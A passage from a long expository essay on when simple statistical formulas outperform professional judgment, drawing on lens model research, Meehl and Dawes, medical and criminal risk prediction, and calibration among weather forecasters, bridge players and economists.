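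The lens model equation shows why the gain was small. Even the best weighted sum of the scores reached only 0.46. The typical psychologist's matching of 0.68 would lower that to 0.31 with perfect consistency, and their actual consistency of 0.77 lowered it further to 0.24. Knowledge that the linear models missed then raised it to 0.28. The model removed the inconsistency but also lost that knowledge.

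Goldberg attributes the inconsistency to causes such as boredom, tiredness and distraction, which lead people to rate the same profile differently on different days. This random variation can only make ratings less accurate. The models were usually more accurate than the clinicians, even though clinicians at the time believed that reading the questionnaire depended on recognising patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum cannot do. Goldberg also cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which the correct answers depended on combinations of size, shape and colour. After training, one participant's judgments correlated 0.84 with the correct answers, and a linear model of those judgments correlated 0.89.

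A model of a judge includes the judge's mistaken beliefs. If a psychologist gives weight to a worthless score, the model will apply that weight to every patient. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, which was better than a model of a typical psychologist. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random variation.

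Later evidence suggests that bootstrapping usually helps a little. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared judges with models of their judgments on 52 tasks. The models did better on 42 of them, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. Models of weather forecasters brought no gain.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a gain of 0.23 after correcting a subset of the data for measurement error and similar problems. This is probably too high, because it equals the models' corrected accuracy (0.62) minus the judges' uncorrected accuracy (0.39). Using the judges' corrected accuracy (0.45) would make the gain 0.17. Corrected figures also overstate what a clinic could expect in practice, because they estimate how accurate people and models would be with perfect measurement.

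### Experts and novices

Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that experts were more accurate than novices. Achievement averaged 0.49 in the 27 environments with experts and 0.56 in the 200 with novices, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Matching was clearly lower for experts (0.68) than for novices (0.83).

The experts had less predictable tasks, however, and relied more on knowledge that the linear models missed (their C averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices). After adjusting for both differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts matched the environment about as well as novices and were more consistent, though the extra consistency was too small to have a detectable effect on accuracy. In bootstrapping, models of the novices beat the novices by 0.11 on average, while models of the experts beat the experts by only 0.01. The experts' higher C may also explain why they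 gained so little.

Other analyses disagree about how experts and novices differ. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the published version of Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis found a negative relation between expertise and achievement. In Kaufmann and colleagues' own data, achievement averaged 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students, but after correction for measurement error, experts were slightly ahead, at 0.47 against 0.46. Kaufmann and Wittmann first found that bootstrapping helped novices (0.12) more than experts (0.03), but their corrected figures reverse the order.

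None of these comparisons is good evidence about the value of experience, because the experts and the students usually did different tasks. In psychology, experts averaged 0.10 and students 0.26. But most of the experts were trying to predict violence by prisoners or psychiatric patients, while many of the students were judging things like a person's intelligence or how well two people got on. Only one of the 31 studies tested both groups on the same tasks, and it had two experts and two students.

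### Learning from outcomes and learning about the task

Kahneman and Klein held that skilled intuition requires rapid, unequivocal feedback. Lens model experiments have compared several kinds of feedback. With *outcome feedback*, people learn what happened after each judgment. With *cognitive feedback*, they get a description of their own judgments, such as how much weight they give each cue. With *task information*, they learn how the cues relate to the outcome.

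Karelaia and Hogarth compared people's first and last rounds of practice, which averaged about 100 trials. The table shows matching multiplied by consistency, a measure of the judge's own contribution that leaves out the predictability of the task.

| Feedback | Environments | Before practice | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
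| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the last column, people who received no feedback improved more than people who learned the outcomes, but the groups did different tasks and started from different levels, so the column doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. After adjusting for these differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information reliably helped, but found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback did. Even task information had no clear effect on the improvement in achievement itself.

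Outcomes that depend heavily on chance are hard to learn from. Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant with an excellent credit record, and the applicant defaults. The officer can't tell whether credit records deserve less weight or whether this was one of the few good applicants who default anyway. An officer who changes the weights after every such surprise will become less consistent without learning anything. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier research which found that outcome feedback helps with simple tasks but can hinder learning when the task is uncertain.

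Task information avoids the problem because someone has already worked out the relationship from many cases, as in the research that medical students learn. Prompt and accurate feedback may therefore not be enough when outcomes are very noisy. But the experiments were short, so they do not rule out that people could learn from thousands of outcomes over a career.

### Do people judge worse when the task is less predictable?

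Kahneman and Klein's other condition was a stable relationship between cues and outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people matched the cues about as well in unpredictable environments as in predictable ones, although they should do worse if they need that stability to learn. Predictability had almost no correlation with matching, and its correlation with consistency, the other part of accuracy that depends on the person, was only 0.08. People were still less accurate when the task was less predictable, as the equation requires.

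Most of these tasks did not require participants to work out which cues to look for, which may be the hardest part of learning from experience. The experimenter supplied the cues in 211 of the 251 environments that Karelaia and Hogarth could classify, and most tasks had only two or three cues. Few of the tasks were close to unpredictable. Predictability averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the data contain little about environments like the stock market.

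High matching also requires less knowledge than it seems. If two unrelated cues vary equally and one matters three times as much as the other, someone who weights them equally will still have a matching score of 0.89. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people bring simple expectations of this kind to a task, and they found the highest matching, 0.91, where the cues were equally important. A person can therefore match an unpredictable environment well without learning much from it.

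One result does not fit this explanation. In tasks with more than three cues, people who had to find the cues themselves matched the environment better than people who were given them (0.80 versus 0.67), so supplying the cues evidently does not guarantee good matching. However, this compares different tasks, and people may have had to find their own cues mainly in tasks they already knew.

In the field studies, which are closer to the work Kahneman and Klein had in mind, consistency did rise with predictability. The correlation was 0.52 across 45 environments, although the correlation between predictability and matching, 0.22, could have been due to chance. This gives Kahneman and Klein some support, but leaving important cues off a study's list could produce the same correlation, because it makes both the outcomes and the judge look less predictable. The meta-analysis does not contradict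 their claim, because it contains few tests of whether people can find valid cues in a very noisy environment.

Predictability can also look higher than it is when a study has many cues and few cases, because an equation can then fit the past by accident. For experts in psychology, Kaufmann and colleagues report an average predictability of 0.80 and an average matching of only 0.17. Two of the studies in those averages used 19 cues to predict violence among 40 patients. In a sample that small, 19 worthless cues would typically produce a multiple correlation of about 0.7. Unless the researchers allowed for this, the violence may have been much harder to predict than the average suggests, and the low matching may not mean that the psychologists ignored good cues.

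Average achievement in Kaufmann and colleagues' data ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.50 in business, but different people did the tasks in each field. In the study with two experts and two students, the same four people forecast both temperature and rain and snow. Their forecasts correlated at 0.96 with the actual temperature but only at 0.71 to 0.74 with the actual rain and snow.

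## When do simple formulas beat trained professionals?

Lens model studies suggest that professionals lose accuracy partly because they combine information inconsistently. One remedy is to have the professional gather the facts and a formula combine them. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, examined how well this works and started a long dispute between psychologists and practitioners.

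Meehl contrasted two ways of making a prediction. *Clinical judgment* means combining information in one's head. The term applies to any profession, so a loan officer who reads a file and forms an opinion of the borrower is using clinical judgment. *Mechanical prediction* means combining information by a fixed rule, table or equation, so that the same facts always produce the same forecast. The facts can come from a machine or a person. For example, an equation can use a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's hostility from 1 to 5.

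### What the comparisons found

Researchers had compared formulas with professional judgment since the 1920s, starting with predictions of which prisoners would succeed on parole. Meehl found about 20 such studies, with outcomes that included success at university, reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. In one early comparison, an equation predicted far better than psychiatric staff did, even though its inputs were vague impressions of the kind that the staff form every day.

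The largest later review is a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues (2000), which covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. When a study contained several groups of clinicians or several formulas, Grove and colleagues compared the best-placed clinicians with the best formula validated on new cases.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 63 | 46% |
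| About equal | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the professionals. Their advantage was especially large in some studies of university grades, throat infections, the length of psychiatric hospital stays, job turnover, suicide attempts and juvenile delinquency. It did not depend much on the type of professional or their experience.

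Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview, possibly because an interview leaves a vivid impression that is only weakly related to the outcome, as Kahneman found when he assessed officer candidates in the Israeli army. This result comes from comparing different studies, so it does not prove that the same clinicians would have done better without the interview.

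The nearly equal number of ties and wins can support either side. Meehl's followers counted a tie as a reason to use the formula, because a formula costs less than a professional's time. That is a good argument for using a formula to sort thousands of loan applications, but a weaker one in a hospital, where a doctor has to examine the patient anyway.

Grove and colleagues also left out predictions about weather, horse races and share prices. Their results therefore don't cover meteorologists or professional gamblers, whose probability estimates are among the best calibrated, or stock pickers.

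A second meta-analysis, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006), focused on mental health. It covered 67 studies from 56 years of research and found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In the 48 comparisons that met its strictest standards, the gain in accuracy was 13%. For violent or criminal behaviour, the gain was 17%, according to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*. The gain also varied with the setting, the kind of formula and how much information the clinicians and formulas had.

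### Why a fixed rule is hard to beat

Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and that 70 of them will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for all 100 is right 70 times. A clinician who knows that some will not recover might predict recovery for 70 and no recovery for 30. If the clinician has no other information about the patients, these predictions will be right, on average, for 49 of the 70 who recover and 9 of the 30 who don't, a total of 58. To do better than the rule, the clinician needs to know something that is not in the record.

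*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses statistical decision theory to explain Meehl's result in similar terms. Recht points out that Meehl's problems had a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that researchers scored the predictions only on average. Under those conditions, even a competent professional would find it very hard to beat a rule based on past frequencies. The result may not hold under other conditions, such as when the professional must first work out what the possible outcomes are.

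A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and the lens model studies found that this consistency in itself improves accuracy. A rule can also use cues too weak for people to notice. If a cue has a correlation of 0.2 with an outcome and both follow a bell curve, a person who is above average on the cue has about a 56% chance of being above average on the outcome. Few people would detect this from experience, because the cue is wrong 44% of the time.

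Several weak cues together can still be useful. When M cues vary equally and receive equal weight, the correlation between their sum and the outcome is

R = Σr / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

where Σr is the sum of the cues' separate correlations with the outcome and r̄ is their average correlation with one another. Ten cues that each correlate 0.2 with the outcome and 0.1 with one another give R = 2/√19, or 0.46. A person who is above average on the total now has about a 65% chance of being above average on the outcome. The formula is still often wrong, but it gains a little from every cue in every case.

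Meehl thought clinicians also did badly because they neglected base rates when they discussed individual patients. This neglect can lead to many errors when the outcome is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default, and a loan officer correctly flags 40 of them but also flags 190 of the 950 who will repay. The officer flags 80% of defaulters and only 20% of repayers, yet just 17% of the flagged borrowers default. If the officer predicts default for everyone flagged and repayment for everyone else, 800 of the 1,000 predictions are right, compared with 950 for a rule that always predicts repayment. The officer's warnings may still be worth having, because a default costs the bank much more than a lost customer. An equation fitted to past loans accounts for the base rate automatically.

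### How crude can the formula be?

Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that clever mathematics has little to do with why formulas beat professionals. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes, while an "improper" one gets its weights some other way, such as by making them all equal.

*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students. The formulas used each applicant's entrance examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings. An equation fitted to half the students reached 0.38 on the others. Putting the three inputs on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48.

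The committee's figure came from only 23 students, all of whom it had already admitted, so it does not show how well the committee separated them from the applicants it rejected. But Dawes found the same pattern in other studies. For each study, he and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, also built 10,000 models with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that better grades, for example, always raised the prediction. The figures in the table are average correlations with the outcome.

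| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings, by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

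Random weights did at least slightly better than the judges in all four studies, because sums of the same cues tend to resemble one another even when the weights differ. This similarity also makes a high matching score easy to reach in the lens model. Somewhat wrong weights reduce accuracy only slightly, provided that each cue is weighted in the right direction and the cues don't tend to support opposite predictions.

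Equal weights even beat fitted ones in three of the studies, because an equation fitted to a small sample partly fits chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they outperform equal ones. The data on grades had 90 students for 10 cues, too few by that estimate. The psychiatric data had 861 patients for 11 scores, and the fitted weights were clearly better there.

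The formulas still depended on experts to choose the cues and to know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes argues that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. The clearest evidence is Hillel Einhorn's study of pathologists, whose overall ratings of biopsy slides were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived. The pathologists had also recorded individual features of each slide, and a regression equation that combined those features did predict survival.

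Bank lending is a more awkward case for the professionals, because a single financial ratio was more accurate than the average loan officer. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers used financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes points out that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities would have classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better. Dawes may have noticed this ratio because it happened to work well in the sample, so the true difference is probably smaller. The officers were also used to far fewer than half of firms failing.

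### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for the professional. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg would abandon that estimate, however good the equation might be, because its inputs don't include broken legs.

Adding broken legs to the equation would not solve the problem, because they are so rare that the past data may contain none, and countless other rare events could also keep someone at home. People understand how the world works, so they can see what a broken leg means for a trip to the cinema without data on other professors with broken legs. A professional who spots such facts should be able to improve on any formula.

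Professionals may also have information that is common but hard to record, such as a patient's colour or the way a borrower avoids a question. Dawes found no study up to 1979 in which clinical judgment beat a formula when both used the same codable information. That finding doesn't cover professionals who have more information than the formula uses.

The eight exceptions in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues weakly support the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature and found no shared subject or type of clinician. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to clinicians having more data than the formulas. But extra data cannot be enough on its own, because clinicians often also had more information in the studies where the formulas did better. The extra data has to be informative and missing from the formula, and the professional has to give it the right weight.

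Formulas can also fail when conditions change. If a formula for predicting loan defaults is based on ten years of rising house prices, it won't show that prices have started to fall, though an experienced lender might notice. Banks' formula for estimating how likely investments were to fail together served them badly in 2008, which shows how costly it can be when nobody notices such a change.

This problem should grow the further ahead a formula predicts. Dawes considered the objection that formulas might lose their advantage over long periods. He replied that the distant future is less predictable for everyone, and that there was no evidence that formulas deteriorate faster than people. His reply was fair, since his critics had given no examples. But a formula built to predict 20 years ahead must rely on cases at least 20 years old, so its data are more likely to be out of date.

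### What happens when people may override the rule

One compromise, based on the broken-leg argument, is to let professionals see the formula's prediction and change it when there is a good reason. Whether this helps depends on how often they believe they have found such a reason.

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 750 right. In 20 of the cases, a decisive fact outside the formula makes its prediction wrong. A professional who reverses only those 20 predictions raises the total to 770. Now suppose the professional also reverses 80 others for reasons that seem equally good but are worthless. Those reversals make about 61 right predictions wrong and correct about 19 wrong ones. The total falls to about 728, below the formula's 750, even though the first 20 reversals were all correct.

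Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, however confident the professional feels. This is hard when the formula is usually right, because the more accurate it is, the fewer errors there are to correct.

Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes an early test from Meehl's book in which counsellors who were shown a formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone. The difference was only borderline statistically significant. This single result is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if counsellors departed from the formula too freely.

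Organisations have sometimes dropped the formula altogether. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors. Some of these may have been real broken-leg cases, which the staff could have corrected one at a time. But Dawes knew of no clinician who had outperformed the formula, so dropping it probably replaced a few obvious errors with more errors that went unnoticed.

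Dawes knew of four American universities that used a formula to screen applicants and left the final choice among those above a cut-off to human judgment. This limits the damage that poor judgment can do, because nobody can admit an applicant with a very low score. But the committee also never sees an outstanding applicant whose score is misleadingly low, and human judgment would be most useful in such cases.

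People can also override a formula too rarely. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of "automation bias", meaning that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Someone who has watched a formula succeed 500 times may not be paying attention when the first broken-leg case comes up. An organisation can find out whether its professionals override too often or too rarely by recording both the formula's prediction and the professional's final one, then comparing them with the outcomes. Dawes recommended that clinicians keep records of their own predictions because people remember the times they beat the formula better than the times they didn't.

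### Diagnosis and prognosis in medicine

Medical prediction includes both *diagnosis*, working out what is wrong with a patient now, and *prognosis*, forecasting what will happen to them. Reviews such as Grove's combine the two, but formulas look much less impressive on diagnosis alone.

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies, covering 13 conditions, that tested a rule and doctors on the same patients. Each rule had to be tested on patients other than those used to develop it. A typical rule is the Wells score, which gives points for certain symptoms and risk factors to estimate whether a patient has a blood clot.

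An accuracy percentage can mislead in diagnosis because it counts a missed blood clot and an unnecessary scan equally, although missing a clot is worse. Sanders and her colleagues therefore looked at how many patients each method declared free of the disease, since those patients could avoid further tests, and at what share of them really had it.

The rule never did better than the doctors on both missed cases and false alarms in the same comparison. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, and in nine of these the rule would have spared more patients further tests. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons. It missed fewer in the other two, but gave more false alarms in both.

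Much of the difference between rules and doctors may come from caution rather than skill. Two methods can distinguish sick patients from healthy ones equally well and still make different mixes of errors if they use different thresholds for calling a patient ill. For example, a doctor who sends nearly everybody for a scan will miss few clots but raise many false alarms. Sanders and colleagues think that rules and doctors differed mostly in this threshold.

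Weaknesses in the evidence could bias the comparison towards either the rule or the doctors. In many studies, researchers applied the rule afterwards from patients' records and may already have known the diagnosis, which would have favoured the rule. In others, doctors knew that every patient would get a throat swab or an X-ray whatever they said, so they could safely declare more patients healthy than they would in ordinary practice. This probably made them look better at avoiding false alarms.

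Only five of the 46 comparisons tested a rule alone against a doctor who could use the rule or override it. In two, the rule alone missed more cases. In the other three, both missed a similar proportion of cases, but in two of those the rule alone spared more patients further tests. None of the studies compared doctors who had the rule with doctors who did not, which is the comparison a hospital would most want.

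Doctors' better results at diagnosis fit the conditions for skilled intuition. The disease is already producing symptoms, the doctor can examine the patient for signs the rule leaves out, and a scan or laboratory test often settles the question within days. A single study can mislead, though. Grove's review includes throat infections among the largest wins for formulas, but Sanders and her colleagues found three comparisons in which the rules and the doctors performed about equally.

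Doctors can beat formulas at prognosis, as they have in intensive care. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies of predictions, made in the first 24 hours after admission, about which patients would die. Doctors distinguished survivors from non-survivors better than scoring systems did. The *diagnostic odds ratio* divides the odds of a prediction of death among patients who die by the odds of one among patients who survive. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08).

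An advantage of 1.92 corresponds to a fairly small difference in accuracy. A scoring system that identifies 75% of the patients who die and 75% of those who survive has an odds ratio of 9. Multiplying that by 1.92 gives about 17, which corresponds to identifying about 81% of each group. The review concluded that both methods were only moderately accurate and of limited use for treatment decisions that early.

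Part of the doctors' advantage may also be self-fulfilling. Doctors in intensive care help decide when to stop treatment, so a patient may be more likely to die if they expect it. But we would also expect this advantage from the private-information argument, because the doctors were at the bedside and could see much that a scoring system left out. They also usually learned within days or weeks whether they had been right.

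### Predicting crime

Forecasts of reoffending lack most of these advantages. The outcome may come years later, it depends on events that nobody can foresee, and the forecaster may never hear about it. Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals still need such forecasts, and many now use risk assessment tools. A typical tool lists factors such as previous convictions and drug use, and the assessor scores each one and adds up the points. These tools often closely resemble Dawes's improper models.

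The older evidence for simple formulas was weaker than the number of studies suggested. Viljoen and colleagues examined earlier reviews in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* and found that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89% had serious flaws. Many used substitutes for professional judgment, such as legal or administrative decisions, which can be misleading. For example, a parole board may keep someone in prison because the crime was serious, even if it doesn't expect another one.

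In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, the same group (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) analysed only studies that compared tools directly with professionals' unstructured judgments. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments of risk, the tools' total scores predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind better than the professionals did. The difference remained after allowing for flaws in the studies, and it held across different populations and settings. This is much better evidence than the older reviews provided, and it supports the same conclusion.

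It is less clear that machine learning improves on a simple tool. By September 2025, researchers had published 38 studies of 40 machine-learning models for predicting violence. Most reported the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who becomes violent than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.68 and 0.99.

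The highest of these figures deserve little trust. Only three of the studies tested a model on data from somewhere else, and 31 had a high risk of bias, mainly because of how they analysed the data. A flexible model can learn the quirks of one hospital's records, just as fitted weights can reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Only eight studies reported calibration. A model that ranks patients well but estimates everyone's risk at twice its true level could lead a hospital to detain many people unnecessarily.

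### When a rule is worth building

Kahneman and Klein think the comparisons show a weakness of people in certain environments, not general incompetence. They expect algorithms to do much better than people under two conditions. When validity is very low but not zero, the useful cues are too weak for people to find and apply consistently. When validity is very high, people can perform almost perfectly but occasionally lose attention, and machines avoid those lapses, as with the automatic trains at airports.

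Between these extremes, Kahneman and Klein expect people to do about as well as formulas, because people usually learn the simple, valid cues from experience with rapid feedback. They note that no comparison has clearly shown clinicians missing a highly valid cue that an algorithm used. Medical diagnosis, where doctors and rules often tie, fits this account well. Reoffending, at the low end, fits too. The loan officers fit less well, because a simple ratio apparently predicted bankruptcy better than most of them did, although feedback is slow when loans fail years later.

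This is still an interpretation, because Kahneman and Klein did not measure the validity of each task in Grove's 136 studies or check whether the formulas' advantage was largest at the two extremes. A professional with better information could still do well where a formula predicts poorly only because it lacks the best cues.

The two psychologists list five conditions for replacing judgment with an algorithm:

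- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- an outcome that people can measure reliably
- a body of similar past cases
- benefits large enough to justify the cost
- little likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete

Personal loans meet these conditions well. Banks make huge numbers of similar loans, record the relevant facts and know who defaulted. Kahneman and Klein report that algorithms have largely replaced loan officers and have made decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. A one-off forecast, such as whether a particular government will survive a crisis, may meet almost none of the conditions.

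Dawes's results reduce the need for past cases. People who know which factors matter, and in which direction, can add them up with equal weights even if they have few past cases or none. Dawes recommended this even for outcomes that nobody could measure for decades, such as how fulfilling a graduate student's career would be. But without measured outcomes nobody can tell whether the formula works, so the case for preferring it to expert judgment rests on results from other tasks and on the experts having chosen the right factors.

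According to Kahneman and Klein, even a successful algorithm needs someone to watch for changes in the environment. That person needs a different skill from the one the algorithm replaced. For example, a loan officer who no longer judges individual borrowers has to notice when the borrowers as a group no longer resemble those in the algorithm's data.

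## Why are weather forecasters accurate and stock pickers not?

Weather forecasters, economists and stock pickers all study large amounts of data and eventually learn whether they were right. They differ in how quickly they learn this, how far ahead they look and whether rivals are trying to profit from the same information. Because they differ in all three ways, comparing the professions can't show which difference matters. Comparisons within a profession are more useful, since the same people may forecast two different things, or the same thing at two distances into the future.

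### A result every day

The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. A forecaster looks at air pressure, winds, distant weather, past patterns and the output of computer models, then writes down the chance of rain in the next 24 hours. A day later, a rain gauge shows whether it rained, and the definition of rain is always the same. Larrick and Feiler add that professional standards and accountability lead most forecasters to study their results, though an unmotivated one could ignore them.

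*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) used results from routine forecasts and experiments in the United States to conclude that forecasters could state probabilities reliably, the meteorologists' term for being well calibrated. The best-known result is that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

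The work on temperature is less famous but arguably more surprising. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) had four Denver forecasters give a range for the day's highest or lowest temperature and a probability that the true figure would fall inside it. For example, a forecaster might give a 75% chance of a high between 61 and 67 degrees. People usually give ranges that are much too narrow, as the information technology professionals did. But the 1977 results indicated that weather forecasters were reliable about temperature as well as rain, so this kind of overconfidence is not inevitable.

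Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Stewart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, looked at accuracy directly and found that temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of how accurate its forecasts would be.

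Rain is harder to forecast than temperature because a shower can soak one suburb and miss the next, whereas temperature varies smoothly from place to place. Feedback is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy, since forecasters learn the results of both equally quickly. The nature of the task matters more here than anything about the forecaster.

Hail is the standard example of fractionated expertise in weather forecasters, who are less skilled at predicting it. Their poor results could come from low predictability, poor feedback or both. Hail is hard to predict because it falls in narrow strips, often for only a few minutes. It is also rare, so forecasters get little feedback. In a town with 120 rainy days and two hail days a year, a forecaster has 1,200 days of rain to learn from in a decade, but only 20 of hail. Some hail also lands where nobody reports it, so the forecaster may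 count a correct warning as a false alarm.

### Bridge players get quick results too

In contract bridge, a pair of players commits to winning a certain number of rounds, and everybody at the table knows within minutes whether they have done it. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren found that experienced players were almost perfectly calibrated when they estimated the chance of success.

In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated the test with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. After the bidding in each deal, players privately wrote down the probability that the contract would succeed. Their 2,318 forecasts were poorly calibrated. Contracts they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time, while those they considered certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time.

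Wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain this. The player trying to fulfil the contract gave much the same forecasts as the opponents trying to defeat it, although wishful thinking should have pushed them apart. Paying for accuracy made no difference either, but this was a weak test. The two tournaments that offered payment had 37 and 40 players, and three winners drawn at random received up to 200 zloty each, depending on their Brier scores. If the prize rose evenly with the score, a player who improved from 0.25 to 0.20 would have had about an 8% chance of gaining 10 zloty, an expected gain of less than 20 euro cents.

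A better explanation may be that bridge players seldom put a number on their chances. They find out whether each contract succeeded, but not how often the contracts they felt certain of succeed. Weather forecasters write down a probability every day, so they can check how often events they gave a particular probability happened. But Keren's experienced players were well calibrated, though they presumably kept no such record. They may have learned from bidding, which rewards players for judging when a contract is likely enough to succeed to be worth attempting.

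The expert bridge players may also have been better judges from the start, since people who play badly have less reason to continue. The bridge studies therefore can't show how much of the experts' advantage came from practice.

### What the forecaster adds to the computer

Weather forecasters rarely rely on their own judgment alone. In Stewart's analysis, they did better than an operational computer model and about as well as a linear regression. But they had guidance from a computer model, so the first result is best described as a person with a computer beating a computer alone. Stewart lists this guidance and high-quality information among the reasons for their accuracy.

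Human forecasters have improved on computer models, but their advantage shrinks as the models get better. In the two decades to about 2012, forecasters at the US government's Weather Prediction Center improved on two American models by 20% to 40% in next-day forecasts of an inch or more of rain. Their advantage over the leading European model was 5% to 15%. For high temperatures several days ahead, they failed to beat the best available guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected them for past errors.

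The forecasters' larger changes to a computer's temperature forecast were often their best. Changes of at least 8 degrees Fahrenheit generally improved accuracy a great deal. This is what we would expect from Meehl's broken-leg argument, and it contrasts with the results of the counsellors who did worse after seeing a formula's prediction. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether an override helped, while the counsellors would have had to wait much longer.

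Machine learning has since improved forecasts further. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while the new ones learn patterns from decades of past weather. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast outperformed the main European physics-based model on about 90% of 1,380 test measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly running its own machine-learned model in February 2025, and the US weather agency introduced several that December. Both kept their physics-based models running.

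These tests compare models with each other, so they don't show whether a forecaster can still improve on the best model. The earlier record suggests that forecasters will have less to add to routine forecasts of temperature and rain. They may keep an advantage for longer in forecasting extreme rainfall at short range, where they improved most on the older models. People can learn to forecast the weather because the relationship between cues and outcomes is stable and an enormous number of cases have been recorded, and the same conditions suit machines.

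### Looking further ahead

Weather forecasting also makes it unusually easy to test whether long-range forecasts are less accurate because forecasters get less feedback on them. After the first week, someone who makes a seven-day forecast every morning gets a result every day, just as someone who makes one-day forecasts does. If the seven-day forecasts are still much less accurate after years of practice, a shortage of feedback can't be the main reason.

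Weather forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Between 2004 and 2006, the rain probabilities of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, were fairly well calibrated up to about three days ahead and less reliable after that, partly because of the broadcaster's own policies, such as artificially avoiding forecasts of 50%. The main difficulty, which no policy could remove, is that small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow. If an error doubles every two days, it is 32 times as large after ten days. Halving the original error would then add only two days of useful forecasts.

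Those gains have nevertheless added up, and a five-day forecast is now about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980. The improvement came from satellites, faster computers and better models, not from feedback, which forecasters already got daily in 1980. Experts may routinely forecast further ahead than the previous generation could, provided that the earlier limit was in the instruments and not in the thing they were trying to predict.

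### Economists and the next recession

Economists forecast far ahead and get feedback slowly. Someone who forecasts the coming year's growth every December will see 30 results in a 30-year career, perhaps four of them recessions. Even those results are provisional, because statistical agencies revise their estimates of output for years.

Professional economic forecasters do best close to the present. Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found in 2010 that the bank's survey of professionals beat simple time-series models mainly at very short horizons, with the advantage fading for later quarters. This is partly because economists are good at working out what is happening now. Official figures for the current quarter come out after it ends, but hiring, shop sales and fuel prices give earlier clues.

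In 2013 the economists Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared many methods of forecasting inflation and found that surveys of professionals beat statistical models, often by a wide margin. They then tested a simple rule that drew a smooth path from the professionals' estimate of inflation in the current quarter to their forecast for the distant future. The rule was almost as accurate as the professionals' full forecasts. The professionals' skill seems to have been mostly in judging where inflation was and where it would settle.

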